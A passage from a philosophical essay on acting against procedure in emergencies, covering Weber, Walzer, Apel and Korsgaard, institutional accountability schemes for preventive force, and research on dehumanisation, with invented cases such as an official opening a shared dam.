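These replies show that the feeling makes sense to the people who have it. To show that it is coherent, Walzer's defenders have to reject premise 2, which they can do by separating two meanings of "wrong". An act can be wrong on balance, meaning the agent should not have done it, or it can wrong somebody by violating that person's claim. If you miss a friend's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you did what you should have done, but you still owe your friend an apology. Similarly, the danger from the bombs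 may outweigh the prisoner's claim against torture without cancelling it. It is therefore consistent to say that the politician ought to have given the order and that he wronged the prisoner.

This reply gives clearer support for a duty to make amends than for guilt or self-condemnation. Walzer mentions that Nozick had proposed a similar duty to make reparations after breaking a rule for good reasons. The duty matters more in practice because the person to whom the politician owes amends can say whether he has made them.

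Success does not remove a politician's guilt for a terrible act. Walzer considers the view, which he finds in the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a good outcome justifies such an act after the event. He answers that the politician might receive absolution from the victims but not from history. The return of Kosovo's refugees may be the best argument for NATO's bombing, but it did nothing for the civilians the bombs killed.

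Walzer objects that Weber's tragic hero decides his own punishment. The hero lies, sends men to their deaths and professes anguish, but nobody can check whether he feels it. Walzer prefers the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for a cause and accept execution for it. He wants politicians to face a definite penalty for a definite crime, though not execution, and he wants other people to set it rather than leaving it to the politician's conscience. He doubts, however, that any authority exists to impose it.

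### Apel: when the other side will not argue

Weber and Walzer say little about the person on the other side of a dispute. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel started from that person. With Jürgen Habermas he developed discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and open argument. Kettner, in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, explains how Apel defended this. Suppose someone argues that other people's objections do not count. By arguing, she asks her listeners to weigh her reasons and accept them freely, which treats them as equals whose objections do count. Apel called this conflict between her claim and her act of arguing for it a performative self-contradiction.

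That defence is the core of part A of Apel's ethics, which covers people who can settle their norms by argument. Consequences already count in part A. A moral norm passes Habermas's test, which Apel accepted as a working rule, only if everyone concerned could freely accept the foreseeable effects of *everyone's* following it. But if you follow a disarmament treaty and your rival does not, the effects on you are very different from those of general compliance, and the test does not cover them.

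Apel added part B for that situation. According to *Towards a post-Levinasian understanding of responsibility*, a book chapter on his use of Weber, he feared that people who followed the ideal unconditionally would leave the responsibility to God, as Weber's Christian does. He asked how people should act where even the state cannot reliably protect them from violence or apply its laws without corruption, let alone in dealings between states. In such conditions, it is often unreasonable to demand that people act as if everyone else were ready to argue in good faith.

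Part B therefore lets someone responsible for other people act strategically, using pressure, incentives or concealment where part A would allow her only to give reasons. In return, she must help create conditions in which the parties could settle their next dispute by argument. Apel also keeps the equal dignity of everyone in the conversation as a guiding idea in part B, so she should still eventually seek the agreement of an opponent who cheats.

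Habermas thought this supplement undermined discourse ethics. The theory was an account of duties, but Apel had added the goal of a world fit for argument and allowed people to set aside their duties to pursue it. Habermas would leave the problem to law. People can reasonably be asked to follow a rule when enforceable law makes others follow it too, so they need good law, not special moral permission to act strategically.

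His first point is serious. The revolutionaries Weber mocked also sought a world without violence, and part B could suit them very well if the better conditions can lie indefinitely far in the future. His appeal to law works inside a functioning state but helps much less between states, where Apel most needed part B. One way to keep part B and answer the first point is to require that the strategic act itself leave the parties better able to resume talking, soon and in a way that both sides can see.

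### Korsgaard: an ideal and a floor

Kant is the usual example of a philosopher who leaves good people helpless against bad ones. In a 1797 essay, he argued that you may not lie to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. He added that if you do lie, and your friend has meanwhile slipped out and meets the murderer in the street, you may be to blame for your friend's death. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's own principles allow a better answer.

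Korsgaard compares two versions of Kant's supreme moral principle. The Formula of Universal Law forbids you to act on a policy that would stop working if everyone adopted it. False promises fail this test, because if everyone who needed money made false promises to get it, nobody would lend on a promise. The lie to the murderer passes because he is hiding his purpose and assumes you do not know that he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everybody always lied to murderers. By deceiving you, he has put himself in what Korsgaard calls a "morally unprotected position".

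The Formula of Humanity is stricter. It requires treating people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes it to rule out any act that works only because the other person does not know about it or cannot stop it, because nobody can assent to such an act. Coercion and deception are therefore always wrong by this standard, even against the murderer.

Korsgaard treats the Formula of Universal Law as a minimum standard that no circumstances excuse anyone from meeting. She treats the Formula of Humanity as a higher standard that people should live up to in ordinary life. When living up to it would make them tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards. It still helps them choose the least objectionable means, and it explains why they should regret even a justified lie. She borrows this structure from John Rawls, whose theory of justice has special principles for conditions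 in which full justice cannot be achieved.

She is trying to avoid the rule of thumb that people may depart from their principles when keeping to them would have very bad consequences. If very bad consequences are enough to justify departing from a principle, it is hard to explain why fairly bad ones are not.

The position of the floor is open to dispute. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law also condemns lying, which would put the lie to the murderer below the floor. In another of Korsgaard's cases, the floor looks too low. A philanthropist pretends to take a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria and give them money. You see through the trick and could lie to get some of the money. Korsgaard concedes that her argument does not forbid this, though she thinks you should just tell him that you know what he is doing. Her permission to lie depends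 on the other person's methods, not his purposes. That makes it harder to abuse, because people can often prove that someone has lied to them but can argue forever about who is evil. But devious people need other protections too.

### A dam on the border

The four accounts give different advice in the following case. Two countries share a dam, and each has promised not to open the floodgates without the other's consent. The upstream country has secretly been storing more water than the agreement allows and falsifying its reports. After a week of rain, two independent sets of gauges indicate that the dam will probably fail before morning. Eight thousand people live below it, and there is no time to move most of them.

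Cole, the official in charge on the downstream side, asks for consent. Her counterparts refuse, because consenting would mean admitting how much water there is. If she announces that she will open the gates anyway, their crew can lock them from the other end. So she would have to send her usual ten o'clock report, as though nothing had changed, and open the gates at midnight. The water would ruin forty farms across the border, whose owners had no part in the cheating.

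On Weber's account, Cole answers for the foreseeable results of either choice. If the town floods, she cannot blame the cheaters, because she knew they were cheating. If she opens the gates, she is responsible for the damage to the farms and for whatever happens to the agreement. Weber thought a civil servant should carry out her superiors' orders even if she has protested that they are wrong, while a political leader is personally responsible for his decisions and cannot pass that responsibility on. If Cole is a civil servant, she should spend the next few minutes trying to reach the minister, and the minister cannot say afterwards that the engineers decided. If nobody answers the telephone, she has to make a political decision without a mandate to make one, and Weber gives no advice for that case.

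Walzer would probably tell Cole to open the gates, and then ask whom she had wronged. The farmers have a strong complaint, while the other government's complaint about the broken promise is weak because it was breaking the promise too. Cole's hands are therefore dirty mainly because of the flood, although the diplomats will talk about the breach. She owes the farmers compensation and an honest explanation, whether or not the town is saved.

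Apel's part B allows Cole's misleading report, because she cannot count on the other side to argue honestly about the water. It also commits her to publishing the readings the next day, admitting what she did and proposing gauges that neither country can falsify. If she instead used the emergency to take permanent control of the dam, she would fail part B, even though the town would be just as safe.

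Korsgaard's minimum standard also permits the false report. The upstream officials think Cole has not noticed their deception, so her lie would work even if everyone in her position told it. In a footnote, however, Korsgaard observes that Kant thought lying worse in itself than coercion, and that it is cleaner to kick the murderer off the porch than to deceive him. If Cole could openly bar the other crew from the controls without anyone getting hurt, she should do that and send a true report. The farmers have deceived nobody, so Korsgaard's argument does not permit Cole to lie to them, and she should warn them as soon as a warning can no longer stop her.

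The upstream country's cheating matters less to Cole's justification than the state of the dam. If the country were cheating but the dam was sound, Cole would have no good reason to flood anyone, and all four accounts would favour exposing the fraud. If the dam were failing but the upstream officials were honest and had misread their gauges, the case for opening the gates would be as strong as it is in the original case. However, Korsgaard's argument for deceiving the officials would no longer apply, and Cole would owe them an apology that she does not owe to cheats.

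### Does responsibility excuse anything?

People who want to do something terrible often say that it would be irresponsible not to. They describe a disaster, point out that they would share the blame for letting it happen, and conclude that they must act. This form of argument doesn't limit what the act may be. Governments have used it to justify wars, and AI companies now use a mild version when they say that it would be irresponsible to leave AI to others.

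Apel made a philosophical version of the charge, arguing that Weber had split public life between a value-neutral rationality, which selects means, and an irrational private choice of ultimate ends. If reasons cannot guide the choice of ends, nobody can show a sincere fanatic that he has chosen badly. Weber's text largely supports this reading, since he refuses to rank causes. Apel did not escape the difficulty completely. He accepted that in rare, extreme situations a person has to decide alone and without sufficient reasons, and leaders who want to act without constraint will naturally claim to be in such a situation.

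Still, the excuse misuses Weber's ethic of responsibility, which requires a leader to accept blame. A leader who says "they left me no choice" shifts it to others, like the syndicalist who blames other people's stupidity. He may also be leaving out foreseeable results that count against him, such as what his followers will do with their new licence or which rivals will cite him as a precedent. Weber also attacked people who use ethics to prove themselves right, including victors who think that winning a war proves they deserved to win.

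A leader can accept blame without losing anything, which weakens this defence. He can announce that he takes full responsibility and still keep his post, which is why Walzer did not trust the suffering hero. Walzer's later work shows how easily measures taken in a real emergency can continue after it ends. *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) argues that a "supreme emergency", an imminent threat of an extreme kind, can permit a country to override even the rights of innocent people. Walzer thought Britain might have been in that position when it decided to bomb German cities, while it was fighting Nazi Germany without any other effective weapon. In his view, the emergency had ended by the middle of 1942 because the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. The bombing continued until 1945, and most of the civilians it killed died after the emergency had ended.

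The charge is therefore fair against anyone who offers responsibility as a reason but will not say what would count against it. An actor who means it can name, before she acts, the evidence that would make her stop and at least one thing she would refuse to do even to prevent the disaster. If she cannot name such a refusal, she has no equivalent of Weber's "Here I stand". Before she sends her report at ten o'clock, Cole could write down in a few lines the water level at which she will leave the gates shut and the number of people across the border whose lives she will not risk to save the town.

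## Accountability for those who act without authorisation

Cole's note does little for the people across the border unless someone other than Cole reads it. When an official acts on her own authority, nobody else has to agree first, so most of the checks on her come afterwards. These checks depend on accountability, a relation in which others can demand information and reasons from an actor and impose sanctions.

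To set up such a relation, people have to settle who answers to whom, by what standard, on what information, and with what sanction. If Berg chains the gate, she might answer to Ames and his customers for whether Ames was the polluter and whether something milder would have stopped him. They would need to see her water tests, and she would pay for the lost trade if she was wrong. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, stresses information and sanctions. He describes eight accountability mechanisms found in democratic societies, some of which are not themselves democratic. An unelected judge, for example, can hold a minister to account.

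Berg's conscience is a poor substitute. She might feel severe guilt over a wrong she recognises, but she would be reviewing her decision with the same beliefs that led her to make it, so she would probably miss an honest mistake.

Publicity is better, but the actor usually decides what to disclose and how long to keep disclosing it. In 2016 President Barack Obama ordered yearly publication of the number of people killed by American strikes outside active war zones, and in 2019 President Donald Trump revoked the requirement. Even full information may change nothing. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war published a damning report thirteen years after the invasion, but it had no power to penalise anyone.

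### A scheme for reviewing preventive wars

Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan designed a scheme with all five parts in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They argued that preventive force can be justified only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attack without making inaction too costly. Under the existing rules, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a justified intervention for bad reasons, and nobody holds either side to account for what it told the Council. Their scheme works as follows:

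1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of states, as a condition of authorisation.
2. It puts its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate what it does.
3. After the intervention, that body judges whether the supporters and the opponents spoke accurately beforehand, and whether the force was proportionate.
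4. Depending on the findings, penalties fall on the states that intervened or on those that opposed them.
5. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state may take it to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own reviews before and after.

Under the scheme that Banta (2018) summarises in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, the threat must also come from somebody planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of basic human rights.

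Buchanan and Keohane saw that a powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse, so they suggested that it place assets in escrow before it acts. To stop the state from vetoing findings against it, they suggested that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, since procedural votes need nine of the fifteen members and no state can veto them.

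The UN Charter requires states that use force in self-defence to report it immediately to the Security Council. But the state writes this report itself, and the Charter sets no criteria for judging the report and no consequences for a bad one. Under the 2004 scheme, an impartial body would write the report and would have to assess whether the state's facts were right and whether its reasons were reasonable.

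### The same raid, with two findings

In a hypothetical case, Norland believes its neighbour Sarn is growing a lethal virus at an army base. Norland tells the Security Council that Sarn will probably release the virus in a rebellious province within a year and kill about 20,000 people. It wants to destroy the base and hold the area for three months, and it expects to kill no more than 60 people. It signs the contract and puts $2 billion in escrow. A permanent member replies that the base makes cattle vaccine, and vetoes the plan. Norland takes its evidence to the coalition of democracies, which questions both sides and approves the plan. The raid kills 75 people.

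In one version, investigators find the virus and written orders to release it. They conclude that Norland described the threat accurately, somewhat underestimated the deaths and used proportionate force. Norland gets its deposit back. The states that opposed the raid may have to pay for rebuilding or supply peacekeepers. Buchanan and Keohane compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but must accept an equivalent burden, such as serving as medics.

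In the other version, the investigators find cattle vaccine. The deposit goes to the families of the dead and to repairs. Norland must still feed and protect the people in the area while its troops remain, but it loses most of its say over how the area is run. The investigators also examine why Norland was wrong. If it hid that all its evidence came from one informant, it deserves a much harsher finding than if several independent sources had misled it.

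Real findings would seldom be this clear. The raid may burn the laboratory, which is a reason to take samples before anyone clears the site. A successful raid also means that no one can see whether Norland's prediction would have come true. If the investigators find the virus but no orders, they know that Sarn could have killed thousands of people, but not whether it would have. They can judge Norland's claims about the base much better than its claims about Sarn's intentions.

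The penalties would also influence how states vote. Suppose a state cares only about avoiding them and thinks the threat is real with probability *q*. Wrongly supporting the raid would cost it *S*, and wrongly opposing it would cost *O*. It will support the raid when (1 − *q*)*S* is less than *qO*, which means when

*q* > *S*/(*S* + *O*).

If the penalties are equal, the state votes for war as soon as it thinks the threat is more likely than not to be real. To make it wait until it is 90% confident, the figure Dipert's simulations suggested, the penalty for wrongful support must be nine times the penalty for wrongful opposition. A poor state might be unable to afford even the smaller penalty and would then have a reason to keep quiet.

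It is also doubtful that every mistaken opponent deserves a penalty. A government that knew about the virus but claimed it was cattle vaccine surely does. A government that said the evidence was too thin may have been right about that, even though the virus was there. It could fairly share the cost of rebuilding, as the comparison with conscientious objectors suggests, but its payment should not be a punishment.

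### Lee's objection and the reply

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argues that anyone who defends a preventive attack must show how its target could be liable for aggression that others merely expect. He objects that Buchanan and Keohane fail to do so, and that good procedures cannot establish this liability. A panel might show with near certainty that Sarn will attack, but near certainty about what McMahan's five-year-old would grow up to do did not make the boy liable to anything.

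According to Banta, Lee called the institutions "ingenious" and thought the proposal did best on consequences. Lee also thought that many of its examples were really humanitarian interventions, pre-emptive attacks or uses of force short of war, so the scheme may be needed less often than its designers assumed.

In their reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane maintained that preventive force could be justified if the decision was made through an appropriate institutional process. Banta reports that they thought the process could help keep such a war proportionate, despite the considerable risks of toppling a regime. This doesn't answer Lee's question, which was about liability.

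Buchanan gave a better answer in a 2007 essay, which Banta also summarises. He argued that the target may already be "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others. Like McMahan's point about planning, this could make Sarn's rulers liable before anyone releases the virus, but it could hardly make the conscripts who guard the base liable. Buchanan calls such people "innocent obstacles" and still allows attacks on the soldiers among them. By calling them innocent, he concedes that they have done nothing wrong. Lee's question therefore remains open for them, because paying their families under the scheme would not show that they were liable.

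### Banta's Iraq

To test whether the scheme would have improved the aftermath of a war, Banta imagines a 2003 invasion of Iraq that meets the scheme's conditions. In this version, investigators confirm that Iraq has banned weapons and ties to terrorists, much of the world accepts the invaders as a legitimate democratic coalition, and the United States agrees in advance to an impartial review. He finds very little in these changes that would have prevented the looting, insurgency and civil war that followed.

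Banta's best evidence is about troop numbers. Research on rebuilding states suggests that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents. Iraq had about 25 million people, so it needed roughly 500,000 troops, but the United States never had as many as 200,000 there. Banta argues that if Washington had announced a force of the required size, Iraqis would have expected a conquest. The scheme therefore gives a government a reason to promise a light occupation, even though one is likely to fail. It also would not have stopped the American administrator from disbanding the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work.

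Banta concludes that even this better-run war would probably have done more harm than no war. He compares it with a bad alternative, in which terrorists use Iraqi weapons against the United States and a defensive war follows. That comparison is shaky because the result depends on how many people the imagined attack kills, which nobody can know. He is also criticising wars that replace a government, so his criticism applies less strongly to a raid like Norland's.

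Part of the gap seems fixable. The scheme penalises inaccurate statements, so the Council could also demand a statement about the occupation, covering the number of troops, the cost, who will run the police and when the troops will leave. A government that gave a low figure to win votes would then be penalised. Banta doubts that an institution could control an occupation without becoming something like a world government. Requiring a plan and checking it later would take much less power than that, although a penalty several years afterwards would not help Iraqis killed in the meantime.

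### Would powerful states submit?

Buchanan and Keohane thought that powerful states would have reasons to accept review, because they need allies who trust them. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. In the first months of the 2003 Iraq War, which it had not approved, the United States paid over 80% itself. A government that agrees in advance to be reviewed, and penalised if its claims prove false, gives allies some reason to believe claims they can't check.

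But the added consequences did not deter the United States from invading. It had also abandoned a legal review it had accepted in advance. It had recognised the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since 1946, with some reservations. But when Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels and mining harbours, it contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point and withdrew from the case in 1985. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed reparation. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid.

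Escrow is meant to address this problem. Buchanan and Keohane cite as a precedent the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States, which set money aside for claims against Iran. That worked largely because the United States had already frozen Iran's assets. Other countries seldom hold the strongest state's assets in a form they could safely refuse to return, so that state would have to deposit the money voluntarily.

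The coalition of democracies has a different weakness, which is that its leaders answer to their own voters and not to the people who would be bombed. Its defenders say that democracies share a commitment to human rights and have a free press to expose bad evidence. But in 2003 Britain, Spain and Poland supported the invasion of Iraq while France and Germany opposed it, so a coalition's verdict could have depended on its membership and voting rule. A coalition that acts after a veto also bypasses a safeguard. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the Council's veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", because it is supposed to stop the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict.

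Buchanan and Keohane, who designed the coalition, eventually came to doubt it. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they warn that democracies could pursue their own interests under cover of humanitarian concern, sometimes without admitting it to themselves. They add that Russia and China would see the coalition as a hostile alliance and might stop cooperating on trade or the climate. They also criticise another group's draft treaty for a "concert of democracies", under which members could authorise force against other states but promised not to use it against each other.

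### Consent in advance, and an ombudsperson for drones

Under a precommitment regime, their preferred alternative, an elected government that fears a coup or mass violence signs a contract with democracies of its choice. These democracies may intervene if violence breaks out that the government cannot control, or if a coup removes it. Claims that an elected leader is slowly becoming an autocrat do not justify intervention, because outsiders could too easily misjudge them. Only a legitimate government can cancel the contract, which it may do at any time, so people who have seized power cannot cancel it. Nine members of the Security Council can also void it, and no state can veto their decision. The interveners must accept review before and after they act.

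This deals with consent far better than the 2004 scheme, because the country at risk chooses its rescuers while it is still free to choose. But the contract covers only violence inside that country, and Sarn would never sign one that let Norland bomb its base. Buchanan and Keohane also admit that the guarantors might fail to come, or might help a protected government repress its own people.

Cyprus had an arrangement somewhat like this, with much weaker safeguards. A 1960 treaty made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of its constitution and allowed each to act alone if they could not agree, but only to restore what the treaty had set up. In July 1974 a coup backed by the military government in Greece overthrew the president. Britain declined to intervene, and Turkey invaded five days after the coup. The coup's leaders fell within days, but in August Turkey attacked again and took more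 than a third of the island, where it still keeps troops. The treaty provided no body to review Britain's decision not to intervene or Turkey's decision to stay.

A third design covers lethal drones. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane thought a treaty infeasible and proposed an informal arrangement that states could strengthen later. States would hold their own drone operators to account and would answer to an assembly of states, a council of non-state groups such as the Red Cross, and an ombudsperson with broad authority to investigate and publicise abuses. Buchanan and Keohane's summary in Just Security, *It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime*, gives the main duties. A state would seek authorisation before a strike when feasible. If the territory has no legitimate government to ask, the state would publicly explain beforehand why it may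 strike without consent. It would publish a plausible rationale within two weeks of any strike and submit to the ombudsperson's investigation.

| | 2004 scheme | Precommitment | Drone regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | States that propose preventive force, and states that oppose it | Guarantors that intervene | States that use lethal drones |
| When others consent | Before the war, in the Council or the coalition | Years ahead, by the country at risk | Before the strike, if feasible |
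| Who reviews | An impartial body | An independent body | An ombudsperson |
| Main sanction | Penalties, perhaps paid from escrow | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation |

The later designs place fewer demands on powerful states, and those states are more likely to accept them. But the designs also rely more on concern for reputation, which did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003.

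None of these institutions exists. In 2005 the world's governments agreed that they should be ready to act together against genocide and similar crimes, but only through the Security Council, where the permanent members kept their vetoes. In April 2022 the General Assembly took a small step towards making states explain their vetoes by deciding to hold a debate within ten working days of each one, though the state that cast it faces no penalty.

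### What an actor can do without an institution

Some of these duties need no treaty. Even if no board or court can review Berg's decision to chain the gate, she can tell Ames a week ahead what she will do and what would make her stop. This gives him a chance to comply or to show her that she is mistaken. Norland could not announce its raid without giving Sarn time to move the virus, but it could leave a dated statement with someone independent, who would open it after the raid.

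The statement should be specific enough that it could be proved wrong. Berg should write down what she thinks Ames is dumping, how sure she is, which milder measures she has tried and how much trade she expects him to lose. She should give a copy to Ames and his customers. People who block a joint decision should give equally specific reasons, because their mistakes can also cause deaths.

She also has to preserve the evidence, including the tests that came out in Ames's favour. She could divide each water sample into three jars and give one to Ames and one to a chemist in the next valley, so that somebody else can repeat her tests in case she is careless or lying.

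Berg should agree to a reviewer before she acts, because afterwards she will be tempted to look for a friendly one. She and Ames could each name one person and let those two choose a third. If Ames refuses to take part, Berg should still find someone who owes her nothing, and promise to unchain the gate if that person finds against her. She could break the promise, but her neighbours would know she had made it.

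Finally, Berg should set aside money for compensation. Customers with a right to use the lane should receive some of it whatever the reviewer finds, since they did nothing wrong, and Ames should receive the rest if he turns out to be innocent. Berg may ask her neighbours to guarantee the sum, because otherwise people without savings could never act. The neighbours would then have a good reason to look at her tests before they sign.

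## Dehumanisation and what is owed to an opponent

When Berg warns Ames a week ahead, gives him a jar of river water to test and sets money aside for him, she assumes that he can listen, object and be wronged. As the quarrel drags on, she may stop assuming this, and then the warning and the jar will seem a waste of effort. Dehumanisation means regarding or treating people as less than human, or as lacking the mental life and moral standing of persons. The evidence that it is what makes atrocities possible is weaker than many people think, but anyone who forces an outcome still has good reasons to avoid it.

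### Vermin, demons and machines

Berg can think very badly of Ames without dehumanising him. She may hate him and wish him ill because he is clever and knows exactly what he is doing. If she blames him for the poisoned water, she assumes he could have chosen otherwise. If she demonises him, she credits him with great cunning and a love of evil for its own sake, so she thinks even his offer to dig her a new well must be part of a plot. She dehumanises him when she decides that he is vermin, or a machine for making leather, and that nobody therefore owes him reasons.

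In an influential 1973 account of massacres that authorities order or tolerate, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman proposed that three processes weaken ordinary restraints. Orders relieve people of the sense that they are choosing, routine breaks the killing into small jobs, and dehumanisation removes the victims from moral concern. Haslam explains in *Dehumanization* that, for Kelman, seeing someone as human involves granting him an identity, as a distinct individual who makes choices, and a community of people who care for one another. Someone stripped of both no longer arouses compassion.

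Haslam's 2006 theory distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. In three studies, he and his colleagues asked people which traits belong only to humans and which are part of human nature. Traits that scored high on one question did not tend to score high on the other. Curiosity, for instance, may be basic to human beings even though other animals share it. Haslam concluded that people can deny either kind of humanness. Denying others reason, refinement and self-control likens them to animals, usually with disgust or contempt, while denying them warmth, feeling and will likens them to objects, usually with indifference. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal also counts comparisons to demons as dehumanisation, but it is useful to treat these separately because people fear a demon for its mind.

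In his later work, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks the dehumaniser sees the victim as a creature that looks human but has a subhuman essence. He thinks that seeing both at once makes the victim seem uncanny (summarised in Over, 2019, *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*).

### Experiments on labels and harm

The psychologists Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published the best-known experiment on dehumanisation in 1975. They put 72 young men into teams of three to supervise groups that were supposedly making decisions in another room. Whenever a group decided badly, its supervisors chose the strength of an electric shock for it, from 1 to 10, though nobody actually received one. Before they started, some supervisors overheard, apparently by accident, an assistant describing the group as perceptive and understanding. Others heard him call it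 an "animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard no description. The men gave the weakest shocks to the "perceptive" groups and the strongest to the "animalistic" ones, rising to an average of about 7 over the session. Sharing responsibility within the team also led to stronger shocks, but the description had a larger effect.

The experimenters decided who heard what, so the label must have caused the difference. It is less clear which part of it did. "Animalistic" likens people to beasts, but "rotten" is a moral insult that one could use against any human being.

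Nour Kteily and colleagues (2015) measured open dehumanisation by showing people a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asking them to place groups along it on a scale from 0 to 100. In one American sample, the average was about 92 for Americans, 81 for Arabs and 78 for Muslims. Across seven studies in three countries, low ratings predicted hostile attitudes and behaviour even after the researchers allowed for ordinary prejudice. Open dehumanisation also rose straight after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and it strongly predicted support for torture and retaliation. The rise suggests that violence causes dehumanisation as well as resulting from it, which makes the correlations harder to interpret.

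A low rating can also mean several things. *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, which used the same picture, examined the reasons Americans gave for their ratings. Some had misread the scale or withdrew their answer. Others thought the immigrants deserved to suffer, but their ratings were significantly higher than those of respondents who called the immigrants less than human.

Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) distinguished violence for gain from violence that people consider righteous. In their surveys, people who saw victims as less able to think and feel were more willing to support sweatshops and drone strikes that kill civilians, but no more willing to support capital punishment or drone strikes that kill terrorists. In further experiments, dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not to harm him for behaving immorally.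 Rai and his colleagues suggest this is because a person who wants to punish needs a victim who can deserve blame and understand why he is suffering.

*The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* seems to conflict with this. It reports that people who dehumanised offenders more wanted harsher and longer sentences for them, regardless of the crime or how outraged they were. But that finding is a correlation, whereas Rai and his colleagues varied the descriptions. The title of *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* offers another explanation. The sentencing research ruled out dislike of the offender, but people can dislike a man without thinking him cruel or dishonest.

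### Cruelty to people seen as people

Over, a psychologist, doubts the whole theory, drawing on the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom. Her best evidence comes from propaganda that people usually cite in support of the theory. In a 1939 tract, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers, which only people can be. Manne adds that perpetrators humiliate their victims and kill some in public as a warning to the rest, which nobody would think of doing to rats. On this view, perpetrators often know that their victims are human, and some forms of cruelty depend on that knowledge.

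Over also denies that being human protects people, or that lacking human qualities exposes them to harm. Parents adore babies, who have very little refinement or self-control, and people spend a lot of money on pets. She suspects that Haslam's results depend on his questions, which compared humans with other species. If he had asked how humans differ from angels, people might have listed greed, jealousy and spite, which they readily see in their enemies. She thinks propagandists compare people to lice because the insult quickly conveys that they are dirty, low and dangerous. Calling them traitors can have a similar effect.

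Researchers in the field did not accept this. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, said she attacked a straw man and ignored much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought she had exaggerated the claims she criticised but had raised questions the field needed. *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, a 2026 defence, concedes that lists of human traits can mislead, since people would credit children with fewer of them for reasons unrelated to dehumanisation. Smith has perhaps the best answer to Manne. If the perpetrator sees both a human and a subhuman creature in the same body, his mixture of insults makes sense, and so does his wish to degrade the victim. But this theory is difficult to test, because it fits both insults that deny the victim's humanity, such as "worm", and insults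 that assume it, such as "swindler".

*Dehumanization and mass violence* tested part of the dispute by counting words for mental states in Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists credited Jews with less and less mental life, as the usual theory predicts. Once the killing began, they credited Jews with more capacity to plan and intend. The researchers suggest that dehumanisation may have given way to demonisation. Word counts cannot show whether either change caused anyone to kill.

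The evidence supports a more modest claim than the popular one. Degrading labels can make people harm others more, at least in a laboratory, and the effect is clearest when they harm for gain. But people can be cruel without dehumanising their victims, and when they think they are punishing the guilty, blame alone may be enough to motivate them.

When someone coerces because a procedure has failed, dehumanisation is therefore a greater danger to bystanders than to opponents. Cole, the official at the dam, blames the officials who falsified their gauges, so she hardly needs to dehumanise them to act against them. She doesn't blame the owners of the forty farms, but if she floods their land, she harms them as a means to save the town, and dehumanisation seems to make this kind of harm easier. So she should be most careful about how she describes the farmers, especially if her report is going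 to call them "acceptable losses".

### Why an opponent is still owed respect

There is a reason not to dehumanise an opponent even if nobody gets hurt. Kant argued in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797) that we may not deny all respect even to a vicious man, though his deeds make him unworthy of it. He rejected punishments such as cutting off a criminal's nose and ears, partly because they make onlookers ashamed to belong to the human species. On this view, Berg wrongs Ames by treating him as vermin, even if Ames never finds out and Berg presses him no harder as a result. Even if Ames is liable to some harm, he can demand to know why Berg is harming him.

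The other reason is that contempt distorts judgements of threat and last resort. The historian John Dower describes in *War Without Mercy* (1986) how many British and American officers before December 1941 thought the Japanese made poor pilots, sometimes because of their supposedly bad eyesight. When Japanese aircraft wrecked the American air force in the Philippines, General Douglas MacArthur thought that white men must have been flying them. Soon afterwards, Allied writers described the Japanese soldier as a superman of the jungle. The Allies first underestimated the danger and then overestimated it, and neither view helped them predict what Japan would do.

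Contempt also makes talks look hopeless too soon. Late in the Cold War, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When people thought the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90% judged it even-handed or good for the United States. When they thought it came from Mikhail Gorbachev, only 44% did. Some of this suspicion was reasonable, since knowing who proposed a plan helps people judge whom it favours. But an actor who halves the value of every offer because of who makes it will give up on talks while acceptable offers remain. These respondents merely distrusted Gorbachev, and contempt would probably have lowered their opinion of the plan further.

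This second reason depends on facts, so it can fail. A cold and contemptuous official might judge a threat accurately, and then only the argument from respect would count against her contempt. Neither reason requires her to trust anyone, and taking Ames seriously as a person includes believing him when he says he will never stop.

### Four duties

The first duty is to keep giving an opponent reasons even after they have failed to persuade him. Kant thought we should look for whatever truth another person's error contains and explain how he went wrong, rather than dismiss the error as absurd. When Berg chains the gate, she should still read and answer Ames's letters. He may have found a second source of pollution, which she would miss if she stopped reading them.

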